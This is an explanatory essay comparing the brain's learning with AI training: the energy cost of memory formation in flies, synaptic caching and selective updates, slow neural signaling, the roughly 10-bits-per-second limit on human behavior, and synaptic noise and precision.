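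The switch between the two forms involves two pairs of neurons that release dopamine. In fed flies, the activity of these neurons rises and falls in slow waves between training sessions, which allows long-term memory to form. In starved flies, the waves are much weaker. Plaçais and Preat engineered flies in which warmth activates these neurons, and heated them to 31°C for a minute after each of five sessions. The starved flies then formed long-term memories, but died about 30% sooner without food and water. Neither heating without training nor heating combined with separately presented odors and shocks affected survival, so forming the memory shortened their lives.

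Starving flies still form long-term memories of odors paired with sugar, even after a single training session. Plaçais and Preat suggest that in the wild, finding food provides more energy than remembering its location uses.

Mammals also seem to restrict lasting changes when energy is short. Öner and Denktaş (2025), in *Metaboplasticity*, describe how low energy in a cell activates the enzyme AMPK, which blocks the signals that start protein synthesis for late LTP, while early LTP continues. The evidence that learning itself reduces survival or reproduction is more mixed, even among insects. Watrobska and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, cite one experiment in which learning shortened honeybees' survival and another in which bumblebees that invested more in learning reproduced just as well.

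### From lost hours to joules

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, converted the lost hours of life into energy. A fly uses about 7 microwatts, so four and a half hours is about 110 millijoules. They checked this against how much flies eat. Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, had found that flies double their sugar intake when they start to form a long-term memory. The extra sugar came to about 42 millijoules, though with a standard deviation of 160 millijoules.

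Girard and colleagues estimated that storing a memory takes roughly 100 millijoules. They guessed that the association between odor and shock holds about ten bits of information, which gives 10 millijoules per bit. A solid-state drive uses about 0.5 nanojoules to write a bit, 20 million times less.

Both measurements have weaknesses. Flies without water may die of thirst before they run out of energy, so their survival time is an imperfect measure of their energy reserves. A fly that eats more after learning also hasn't necessarily used more energy. ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (2026) describes experiments in which learning about a threat takes over one of the fly brain's sugar sensors and produces hunger that doesn't reflect the body's reserves.

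### Temporary storage before permanent change

If storing one simple association takes a lot of energy, a brain that stores thousands has a strong reason to save energy. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, studied how it could do so. They started with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns into two groups. Whenever it sorts a pattern wrongly, the strength of each of its synapses moves one step up or down. They assumed that every step uses the same amount of energy in either direction.

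Most of that energy is wasted, because corrections for one pattern partly undo those for another. For P random patterns and N synapses, learning takes about 2P/(2 − P/N)² corrections. A perceptron with 1,000 synapses can store at most 2,000 patterns. To learn 1,900, it makes about 380,000 corrections, but if the steps are random, a typical synapse ends up only about 490 steps from where it started. Moving it there directly would use nearly 800 times less energy. Li and van Rossum put the ratio at about 900, because the steps in simulations cancel slightly more than random ones would. The waste grows steeply as the number of patterns approaches the maximum; for 1,000 patterns, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 56.

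Synaptic caching, a proposed way to save energy, divides each synapse's strength into a temporary part and a permanent part. Corrections go into the temporary part, which uses little energy but decays. Only changes to the permanent part require the full amount of energy. When the temporary part of any synapse passes a threshold, the neuron adds the temporary parts of all its synapses to their permanent parts and resets the temporary parts to zero.

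Synapses save energy by letting corrections cancel out before they become permanent. Suppose the threshold is ten steps. A synapse moving at random takes about 100 corrections to reach it. The synapse then makes one permanent change of ten steps instead of 100 changes of one step each, which uses a tenth of the energy.

A higher threshold saves more energy, up to a point. Temporary changes may need energy to maintain, and they fade, so a neuron that waits too long to make them permanent loses what it has learned and needs more repetitions. If temporary changes needed no energy and never faded, it would be best to make them permanent only at the end of learning, and energy use would fall to the theoretical minimum. If maintaining them took enough energy, caching would save nothing. Between these extremes, a higher threshold often saves energy but makes learning slower.

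Caching also saves energy in larger networks. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, it cut energy use by 80% when temporary changes used no energy and didn't decay. A network that learned to recognize handwritten digits used at least 20 times the minimum energy without caching, and close to the minimum with it under favorable assumptions.

Real synapses behave somewhat like this. In experiments on synaptic tagging and capture, strong stimulation of one synapse can also preserve recent, weaker changes at other synapses on the same neuron. It is harder to establish whether the purpose is to save energy.

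### Changing fewer synapses

Brains also seem to limit how many synapses change permanently. Learning a movement, for example, alters synapses only on certain branches of a dendrite. By contrast, the standard training method for artificial networks adjusts every connection at every step. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (van Rossum and Pache, 2024) tested how much of this adjustment a network needs.

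Van Rossum and Pache trained networks to recognize handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, which takes at least 10^8 synaptic updates. Larger networks needed slightly fewer examples but many more updates. They then allowed only a random subset of connections to change. Choosing a new subset for every example saved no energy, because learning slowed in proportion. Using a fixed subset saved a lot of energy, especially when the connections formed complete paths from input to output. Energy use then no longer depended on network size, although final accuracy was lower when the subset was small.

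Another rule avoided this loss. The network calculated all the updates for each example but made only the largest, changing about 1% of the connections between its first two layers. Different connections changed from one example to the next, so nearly all the network's capacity remained available, and its final accuracy barely fell. This rule greatly reduced the number of updates but not the total amount of change. How much energy it would save a brain is unclear, because nobody knows whether synapses use a fixed amount of energy per update or an amount proportional to the update's size.

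Van Rossum and Pache estimated that changing all 300 billion synapses in a macaque's primary visual cortex would take about 100,000 times as many updates as necessary. This extrapolates far beyond the small digit-recognition networks behind their results, but it is plausible that a larger brain would save more by changing only some of its synapses.

### How cheap plasticity can be

Karbowski approached the question from the chemistry of a single synapse in a rat's brain, adding up the energy used by each known process.

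| Process at one synapse | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Fast signaling | 8,400,000 |
| Phosphorylation during LTP | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Moving receptors along the surface | 8,200 |
| Renewing the spine's internal skeleton | 8,000 |
| Removing calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |

Plasticity uses 4 to 11% as much energy as fast excitatory signaling, or about 1 to 9% of the cortex's total. Nearly all of that energy goes to phosphorylation, which is also the least certain part of the estimate. Karbowski had rates for only one highly active enzyme and assumed that 10% of a synapse's proteins are working at about that rate. If the share were 30%, plasticity would use 12 to 33% as much energy as signaling.

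These percentages don't directly contradict the fly results, because they describe a continuous share of the brain's power, while the flies' lost hours measure the total energy an animal uses to form one memory. When the brain's total energy use is large, even a small share of it can be enough to form memories that each take a lot of energy.

But synaptic chemistry uses far too little energy to explain the fly figure. Girard and colleagues calculate from Karbowski's work that an hour of intense phosphorylation at one synapse uses 9 picojoules. A thousand synapses would use 9 nanojoules, about ten million times less than a fly's 100 millijoules. (Their paper gives the gap as three orders of magnitude, but the difference between its own figures is seven.) Ten billion synapses would have to change to use 100 millijoules in an hour, and a fly has only about 50 million.

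The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about which kind of change uses more energy. In *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* (2021), Karbowski estimates that late LTP uses much less energy than early LTP, whereas in flies the lasting form of memory is the one that shortens lives.

Both results can be true if most of a fly's energy goes to something other than modifying synapses. Girard and colleagues suggest that the brain may replay the experience many times, or that training may change the fly's behavior or physiology in ways the control experiments missed. They propose teaching flies two associations instead of one. If the energy use doubles, the synapses are probably responsible. If it hardly rises, much of the energy is a fixed overhead, and dividing it by the number of bits makes little sense. Caching and selective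 updates would then save only a small part of the total, since both models include only the energy used to change synapses.

### A lifetime of memories

If the fly figure applied to people, storing the 10^9 bits that an adult's memory is commonly estimated to hold would take 10^7 joules. A 20-watt brain uses that much energy in about six days. It equals 2,400 food calories, roughly what a person eats in a day. A solid-state drive could write the same number of bits with half a joule.

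Spread over 30 years, 10^7 joules averages 0.01 watts, or 1/2,000 of the brain's power. Even if each bit took 100 times as much energy, the average would be one watt, about as much as demanding mental work adds to the brain's power use.

The true figure for people could be higher than the fly's, because a human memory may involve many more synapses and because, in Li and van Rossum's model, each additional memory uses more energy as a network fills up. It could be lower if the fly's energy use is mostly overhead, since a person who learns many things in one day could spread that overhead across all of them. The 10^9 bits also leave out everything people learn and later forget.

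The fly figure is clearly too high for a single synapse. At that rate, storing one bit in each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 10^12 joules, 50 times what the brain uses in 30 years. *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines* (2024) uses a theoretical model to estimate that storing a bit in early LTP takes about 10^7 kT, or 4 × 10^-14 joules, less than one 200-billionth of the fly figure.

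The total energy supply is therefore unlikely to limit how much a well-fed person can learn. Energy may still have shaped how people learn, because food was often scarce for most of evolutionary history. When food is scarce, an animal does better if it stores only what is likely to matter. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* treats storing a memory as an investment decision, in which the animal weighs the memory's future value against the energy it needs to survive. A brain built on that principle would let most changes fade unless repetition, reward or surprise marked them as important, even when food is plentiful.

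### What a machine gains

A machine can make every change permanent immediately, without waiting for repetition. Ordinary AI training does this at every step, so today's training efficiency already includes any benefit.

The benefit also looks small. In van Rossum and Pache's experiments, learning was slightly slower when only the connections with the largest updates changed. A network can take advantage of its size if all its connections can change. With ten times as many units in its middle layer, it reached 95% accuracy with about 44% fewer examples. But each example took ten times as much computation, which is the same trade-off as in the Chinchilla formula.

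Rewriting parameters, like fetching them, uses little energy when developers train on many examples together, because they combine the corrections into one change, as caching does. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 million per parameter in a step of a million tokens. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly a picojoule for each operation on 16-bit numbers, so these calculations take about 6 microjoules, while rewriting the parameter in external memory takes around a nanojoule. If a machine learned from one token at a time, rewriting its parameters would use over a hundred times as much energy as the calculations. Caching and selective updates could then save a lot of energy.

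## Slow signals and the pace of thought

The energy supply limits how many spikes the brain can send, but more energy would do little to speed up each spike's effect. That speed depends on how quickly channels open, transmitters act and voltage spreads along a fiber. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run two billion cycles a second. This ratio of seven orders of magnitude greatly overstates how much faster current AI systems think, and it has little bearing on how efficiently they could learn.

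### How long one step takes

A spike lasts about a millisecond. The sodium channels that produce it then stay shut for another millisecond or so, and the neuron needs a few more to recover fully. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, but most neurons in the cortex rarely sustain more than 100 spikes a second. Lennie estimated from the cortex's energy budget that they average less than one.

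Crossing a synapse adds 0.5 to 1 millisecond, while calcium flows in and triggers the release of transmitter. The receiving neuron then needs time to collect enough input to fire, because its membrane charges gradually. The step from one neuron's spike to the next neuron's typically takes 5 to 10 milliseconds.

Distance adds to the delay. In a bare axon, each patch of membrane has to set off the next. Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with small gaps. The spike regenerates only at the gaps, and the voltage spreads quickly between them. The table gives typical speeds and the time each fiber would take to carry a signal 15 centimeters, roughly the length of a human brain.

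| Fiber | Diameter | Speed | Time for 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin axon without myelin | 0.3 micrometers | 0.5 m/s | 300 ms |
| Ordinary long axon with myelin | 1 micrometer | 6 m/s | 25 ms |
| Thickest nerve fibers in the body | 20 micrometers | 120 m/s | 1.3 ms |
| Optical fiber | | 200 million m/s | 0.75 billionths of a second |

In half a second, the brain can fit in 50 to 100 steps between neighboring neurons, or only about 15 if every step crosses the whole brain on an ordinary long axon. Many everyday responses have to take less than half a second. According to *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain*, a visual signal needs about 60 milliseconds or more to get from the retina to the visual cortex, and pressing a button in response to a light takes about 200 milliseconds, which is enough time for 20 to 40 steps between neighboring neurons.

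A language model also works in steps, because each token has to pass through the network's layers in order. Large models with published designs have roughly 60 to 130 layers. For a single token, a model with 100 layers takes about as many steps as the brain takes in half a second to a second. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, it goes through 5,000 layers in half a second, which is 50 to 100 times as many steps as the brain takes in that time. Its chips run through nearly a billion clock cycles in the same half second. Each layer takes about 180,000 of those cycles because it involves a huge number of operations and a lot of waiting for data.

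### Why most of the brain's wiring is short

Faster nerve fibers take up a lot more room. With myelin, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the volume. Without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fiber four times as thick, with sixteen times the volume. A thicker fiber also has more membrane to charge, so each spike uses more energy.

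*Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) describes how tightly the brain is packed. A cubic millimeter of mouse cortex contains 100,000 neurons, 100 million synapses and four kilometers of axon averaging 0.3 micrometers in diameter. The axons alone fill more than a quarter of the cube. If their diameter doubled, they would need more space than the whole cube.

Axons and dendrites together make up about 60% of grey matter, and Laughlin and Sejnowski cite an analysis showing that this share minimizes local delays. The result follows from the square-root rule. If every axon and dendrite became twice as thick while the neurons kept all their connections, the tissue would swell to 4.3 times its volume and push the neurons 63% farther apart. Signals would travel only 41% faster, so delays would grow by about 15%. Halving the thickness would reduce signal speed by a larger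 proportion than the distance between neurons, so delays would grow by about 14%.

Evolution kept delays down mainly by keeping connections short. Two neurons in the same millimeter-wide column of cortex have about a 1 in 100 chance of a direct connection, compared with about 1 in a million for distant neurons. Even so, long-distance fibers take up 44% of the volume of the human cortex. Their share grows with brain size, because a larger brain needs more of these fibers and each must be longer. If their thickness stays the same, doubling the grey matter multiplies the volume of long-distance wiring by about 2.5.

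Larger brains mostly run about as fast as smaller ones, even though their signals have farther to travel. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. A small number of thick, fast axons may make up for the longer distances. Jiang also discusses neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles set the pace. Muscle proteins are much the same across mammals, so commands have to arrive within similar times regardless of brain size.

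The nervous system can also work around slow fibers. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019) gives the example of riding a mountain bike down a twisting, bumpy trail. Most people can do this without crashing, although their nerves cannot be both fast and accurate without taking up more space and energy. The paper's explanation is that the brain controls movement in layers, which makes the whole system less limited than its parts.

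Computers also have wiring problems, and wires take up as much as 90% of the volume of some chips, but distance slows computers far less than it slows brains. An optical fiber can carry a signal across a 100-meter data center in half a microsecond, while a signal traveling along an ordinary axon takes 50,000 times as long to cross the brain. A learning algorithm that needs constant communication between distant parts would therefore suit a machine much better than a brain.

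### Ten bits per second

Human behavior is slow even compared with neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to pick one option from about a thousand.

For example, an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute types two words, or about ten characters, every second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Small differences in how hard they strike the keys don't count toward the rate, because they don't change the text.

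Slow fingers are not the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder needed 5.5 seconds to take in the one in front of him. That is 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
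|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

The higher figures for speaking and reading don't fully account for redundancy in language or errors of comprehension, so the true rates are lower. Other experiments give even lower rates. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting and prioritizing information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

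The senses take in far more information than behavior uses. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Behavior uses about one bit in every 100 million. The retina removes some of the excess, but estimates of how much vary widely. Zheng and Meister calculate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, while *The restless brain* puts the flow at 1 million.

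Critics mostly dispute what should count as information. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by The New York Times (2024), objected that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* tries to estimate the missing information in a person's movements. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and posture updates ten times a second, describing it takes about 465 bits per second. But this treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the one before, which makes the figure too high, just as an estimate for typing would be if it ignored the predictability of English. Angle also writes for Paradromics,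 which makes high-capacity brain implants. His other example is more persuasive. A player who throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog makes a one-bit decision, but getting the ball in takes much more information.

Ten bits per second is a plausible estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, but it is too low for everything the nervous system does. Jiang adds that people might form plans or thoughts faster than they can express them, though nobody has measured this.

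A single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and the brain has billions of them, so slow neurons do not explain the limit. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people pursuing only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. It is unknown why they can't consider hundreds at once, given that a realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons. Running the same brain ten times as fast would presumably raise its rate to 100 bits per second, but a brain with ordinary neurons and several simultaneous trains of thought could match that.

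Zheng and Meister think that 10 bits per second also limits how much the brain can store. At that rate, a person who learned without a break for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They argue that unconscious learning adds very little, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world where edges covered 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, which is a change of only about two bits.

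But that example covers one very simple property of what the kittens saw. Artificial networks that train on unlabeled images learn textures, shapes and kinds of objects, which takes far more than a few bits, and infants may learn in a similar way. The limit on deliberate choices is therefore weak evidence about how much data the brain learns from. Still, people born blind have normal intelligence, so most of the billion bits per second from the eyes cannot be essential to it.

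### Faster learning and more efficient learning

Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Like any sped-up copy of a brain, it would take less time but need just as much computation and experience.

Even the saving in time has a limit, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. At 100 to 200 steps per second, thirty years of human learning contains 100 to 200 billion sequential steps. A machine that goes through 10,000 layers per second would need four to eight months to do as many. More chips would let it do more within each step, but it would still have to do the steps in order.

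AI developers get around this by training on many examples at once. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million. It makes a million updates, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through about 100 layers. That is 200 million sequential steps, 500 to 1,000 times fewer than in a human life. In this sense, human learning is much more serial than AI training, even though neurons are slow.

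Large batches waste some data and computation, because many examples in a batch call for the same correction. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect and defined a critical batch size, at which training needs twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of updates. Developers who train at that size could save up to half their computation by using much smaller batches, but the run would take far longer. Faster sequential processing would make such runs practical, so speed can indirectly raise training efficiency, though in this case by at most a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude).

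### Does slowness keep the brain's algorithms shallow?

Because neurons are slow, an animal that has to react within a fraction of a second cannot use an algorithm that needs thousands of sequential steps. This favors algorithms that do many things at once in few steps. Davidson and Houlden include slow communication among the physical constraints on the brain's algorithms. Machines would gain from escaping this constraint if algorithms with more sequential steps learned more efficiently.

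Depth makes surprisingly little difference to how well language models predict text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48. By their scaling law, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much computation, so making the model eight times deeper helped less than doubling the computation would have.

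Depth matters more when a network learns to act. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations. Most networks for such tasks have two to five layers. Going from 4 layers to 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid threw itself toward the target, while with 16 it learned to walk upright. Widening the network helped much less. But 64 steps would take the brain only about half a second, so most of these gains are available to it too.

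The effect is larger on puzzles that need a long chain of deductions. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a two-layer network to improve its answer by running through the same layers repeatedly. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and shuffled versions of them, it solved 87% of a large set of very hard ones. A larger network that had to answer in a single pass solved none. Depth can therefore greatly raise sample efficiency when a problem has many dependent steps.

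The brain can reuse its circuits in the same way, since its neurons form loops. Someone who spends ten minutes on a Sudoku has time for 60,000 to 120,000 steps. Slow signals rule out deep computation only when an answer has to come quickly, and much human learning is not rushed. Evidence from language models and robots suggests that the extra depth from faster signals would, by itself, improve training efficiency only a little, probably by less than a factor of two for learning from text.

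### Rehearsal between experiences

Slowness also limits how many times a learner can go over one experience before the next arrives. At a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words per minute, a listener hears a new word every 375 milliseconds, which leaves time for 40 to 75 steps. A learner ten times as fast could process each word ten times before hearing the next.

Training repeatedly on the same experience can replace a good deal of new experience. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues trained a system on roughly two hours of play per Atari game, and it learned to play about as well as people do. They used larger networks than usual and updated them eight times for every action, compared with once every four actions in the best-known earlier system. At the games' normal speed, that is 120 updates per second, many more than a brain could make one after another.

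But each extra update takes computation, so rehearsal, like repeated text, raises sample efficiency without adding to headroom. The brain gets some of the same benefit when it replays experiences during rest.

### When the world sets the pace

Faster thinking saves little time when the learner has to wait for results. Jiang describes learning to ride a bicycle as a cycle of making an error, sensing it and correcting it. A bicycle takes a noticeable fraction of a second to start falling, however fast the rider thinks. A farmer who wants to compare two ways of planting has to wait for the harvest.

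If a learner spends a share w of its time waiting and the rest thinking, making its thinking s times as fast reduces the total time to w + (1 − w)/s of what it was. When waiting takes up half the time, thinking thirty times as fast makes learning only 1.9 times as fast, and even unlimited thinking speed could only double the speed of learning.

A fast thinker could also choose better experiments and learn more from each. Forethought allows for this in its estimate of how much AI systems would speed up AI research. Its simple model holds computing power for experiments fixed and assumes that progress rises with the square root of thinking speed. Researchers who think thirty times as fast would then make progress 5.5 times as fast. Thirty times as many researchers would make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

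People may be slow partly because they had no need to be faster. Zheng and Meister suggest that human ancestors lived in surroundings that changed slowly enough for 10 bits per second to be enough, and that people then built roads and intersections for drivers with the same limit. Machines could use roads designed for much faster reactions. They can also practice in simulations that run faster than real time, but simulations require computation too, and developers can build good ones only for the parts of the world they already understand.

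## Noisy signals and imprecise synapses

The brain's signals are unreliable as well as slow. A spike that reaches a synapse often has no effect on the next neuron, and when it does, the size of the effect varies. A computer gets the same answer every time it multiplies the same two numbers. This exactness would give AI more room to learn better than the brain if noise made the brain waste much of its computation or experience. But AI developers have recently been giving up exactness to save time and energy, and some noise may help a brain learn.

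### Where the noise comes from

A neuron stores its transmitter in packets called vesicles. When a spike lets calcium in, a vesicle may or may not empty into the gap between that neuron and the next. Neuroscientists describe a synapse with three numbers: how many sites can release a vesicle (n), the probability that each site does so (p), and the size of the response to one vesicle (q). The average response is n × p × q, but the actual response to each spike depends on chance.

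*Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* (Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a spike releases transmitter at single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories of facts and events. The team used a protein that glows when it binds the transmitter glutamate. A spike released transmitter only 26% of the time with calcium close to its natural level, and 87% of the time with four times as much calcium. Neighboring synapses on the same axon failed independently, so the failures were probably due to chance at each synapse rather than to spikes dying out along the axon.

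Other synapses are more reliable. *Neurotransmitter content heterogeneity within an interneuron class shapes inhibitory transmission* reports an average failure rate of 16% at one type of inhibitory connection in the cerebellum, though the size of the response varied widely even without failures. *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* states that medium and strong connections in the neocortex rarely fail, while the weakest can fail almost every time.

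The receiving neuron also adds noise, because its ion channels open and close at random. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) lists ten sources of variability at a synapse. One is the small number of NMDA receptors, the channels that admit the calcium that starts learning. A spine has only 2 to 20 of them, and just a few conduct at any moment. Over longer periods, the number of receptors on a spine also drifts. Karbowski points out that this drift would erase a synapse's stored strength if the synapse did not use energy to counteract it.

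### Why precision takes energy

A neuron can reduce noise by averaging many signals. Suppose each signal has an average size μ and a typical error σ. The total of n independent signals averages nμ, but its typical error is only √n × σ because positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the relative error is σ/(μ√n). Halving the relative error takes four times as many signals, and four times as much energy if each signal uses the same amount.

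If a synapse releases either one vesicle or none, with probability p of release per spike, the relative error after n spikes is √((1 − p)/(np)). Dürst and colleagues measured a release probability of 26%, which makes the error for a single spike 169% of the average response. Reducing the error to 10% takes 285 spikes, and reducing it to 5% takes about 1,140.

The signals can come one after another from the same neuron or all at once from many. By Lennie's figures, a human cortical neuron receives about 2,800 spikes per second, or 28 every 10 milliseconds. If all 28 arrived at equally strong synapses with a release probability of 26%, random release alone would give their total an error of about 32%.

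Averaging over many neurons also works less well when they share noise. If the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of r, averaging any number of them is no better than averaging 1/r independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand neurons are about as good as 91 independent ones, and a million are no better than 100.

Inhibitory neurons can reduce these correlations. Barta and Kostal (2024), in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, simulated a patch of cortex with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. Stronger inhibition made the neurons' errors more independent, but the network then needed more input, and so more energy, to produce the same number of spikes. When the neurons shared much of their input, moderate inhibition still increased the information transmitted per ATP molecule.

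Digital hardware can gain precision with a much smaller increase in components than the increase in signals needed when averaging out noise. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs roughly four times as many components as one for 4-bit numbers. Gaining four bits by averaging noisy signals takes 4^4, or 256, times as many signals.

### Underfed mice and blurred vision

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) showed that the mouse brain can give up precision to save energy. They restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15% less, and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording, so that the results would reflect long-term scarcity and not momentary hunger.

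In the underfed mice, excitatory currents into the neurons were 29% smaller, which cut the energy needed to reverse them by the same proportion. The synapses had as many active receptors as before, but each let through less current. The neurons still fired at their usual rate because their membrane resistance rose, so that a given current changed the voltage by 22% more, and because their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the spike threshold.

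The same adjustments amplified the neurons' own noise, which probably came from the random opening of ion channels. Small inputs that normally had no effect now sometimes caused spikes. Neurons in this part of the brain respond best to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles each neuron responded to became 32% broader. A simple model in which only the noise changed predicted that the range would broaden by 36%.

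The loss affected only fine distinctions. From the activity of the neurons, Padamsey and colleagues could tell an outdoor scene from one of the mouse's cage as well as before, but they were worse at telling apart similar scenes from one place. They also trained mice to swim toward one striped pattern and away from another. Underfed mice learned the task as well as the others, and did worse only when the stripes differed by less than 10 degrees. (Of the three angles tested, the difference was statistically significant only at 7.5 degrees.)

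The trigger seems to be leptin, a hormone released by fat. Underfed mice had less of it, and ten days of added leptin restored normal precision in their visual cortex, although they were still underweight.

The effect may be much weaker in females. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) found that female mice kept most of their leptin after losing the same share of body weight as males. Energy use in the females' visual cortex fell by 12%, compared with 24% in males, and the females' neurons became 13% less selective for angle, compared with 27% in males. Neither change in females was statistically significant, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

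The experiment is good evidence that a well-fed brain spends energy on precision. It doesn't show that more precision would improve learning, since the mice with noisier neurons learned just as well. But the training task was easy, and a harder one might have shown a difference.

### Energy budgets for single synapses

*Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026) looks for the same trade-off in individual synapses. The paper assumes that a synapse has a fixed energy budget and uses it to make its responses as consistent as possible without changing their average size. The synapse can do this by raising the probability of releasing a vesicle, which requires pumping out more calcium afterward, or by keeping more vesicles ready.

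Under these assumptions, precision (one divided by the variance) rises with the fifth power of the energy budget, so doubling the energy makes a synapse 32 times as precise, a much larger gain than averaging gives. Precision rises this steeply mainly because the odds of release rise with the fourth power of the calcium level, so a little more calcium makes release far more reliable. The number of vesicles accounts for the remaining power.

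They tested the model on recordings of 95 connections, made before and after researchers changed each connection's strength. The recordings came from five sets published between 1992 and 2007. Most connections also became more reliable, and those whose strength changed most usually gained the most reliability. The model predicted their new variability better than two simpler rules did.

However, Malkin and colleagues inferred each energy budget from the synapse's behavior rather than measuring it, and the fifth power depends on which energy uses they included. They left out the currents in the receiving neuron, the largest item in Lennie's energy budget for a spike. Their analysis therefore supports a link between learning and reliability more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of the energy that precision requires.

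### How many bits a synapse holds

A synapse can transmit unreliably and still store its strength precisely, just as a biased coin has a fixed bias even though its tosses vary. Bartol and colleagues estimated this precision from electron microscope images of rat hippocampus by comparing pairs of spines on the same dendrite that received input from the same axon. The two synapses in each pair had the same history of spikes on both sides, so perfectly precise learning should have made them equally strong. Stronger synapses sit on larger spines, so differences in size within a pair show how imprecise the learning was.

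The volumes of the paired spines typically varied by only 8.3% around the pair's average, whereas the largest spines in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues asked how many distinct sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighboring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is log(60)/log(1.17), or 26, which is equivalent to 4.7 bits of information.

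Setting a strength that precisely takes many spikes, because each one gives the synapse only a noisy sample of the activity it is responding to. Bartol and colleagues calculated the minimum if random release were the only source of noise:

| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,306 | 22 minutes | 52 seconds |
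| 20% | 581 | 10 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 50% | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, even the last row would take 15 minutes. A brief experience therefore can't set any one synapse very precisely, so the brain has to spread what it learns over many synapses or replay it later.

The estimate of 4.7 bits is based on very few pairs and is sensitive to extreme values. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, note that adding one unusually large spine from an earlier study would raise the number of sizes from 26 to 39. Their newer method sorts the spines into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair, so the extra spine would add only one bin. On the same rat data, this method gives 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, but this result depends on just ten pairs.

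*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses another method and reports lower figures, 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals and about 2.7 for rat hippocampus. All these figures describe what an observer could learn by measuring the spine directly. The brain can read a synapse only through spikes, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that a network may be able to retrieve less information.

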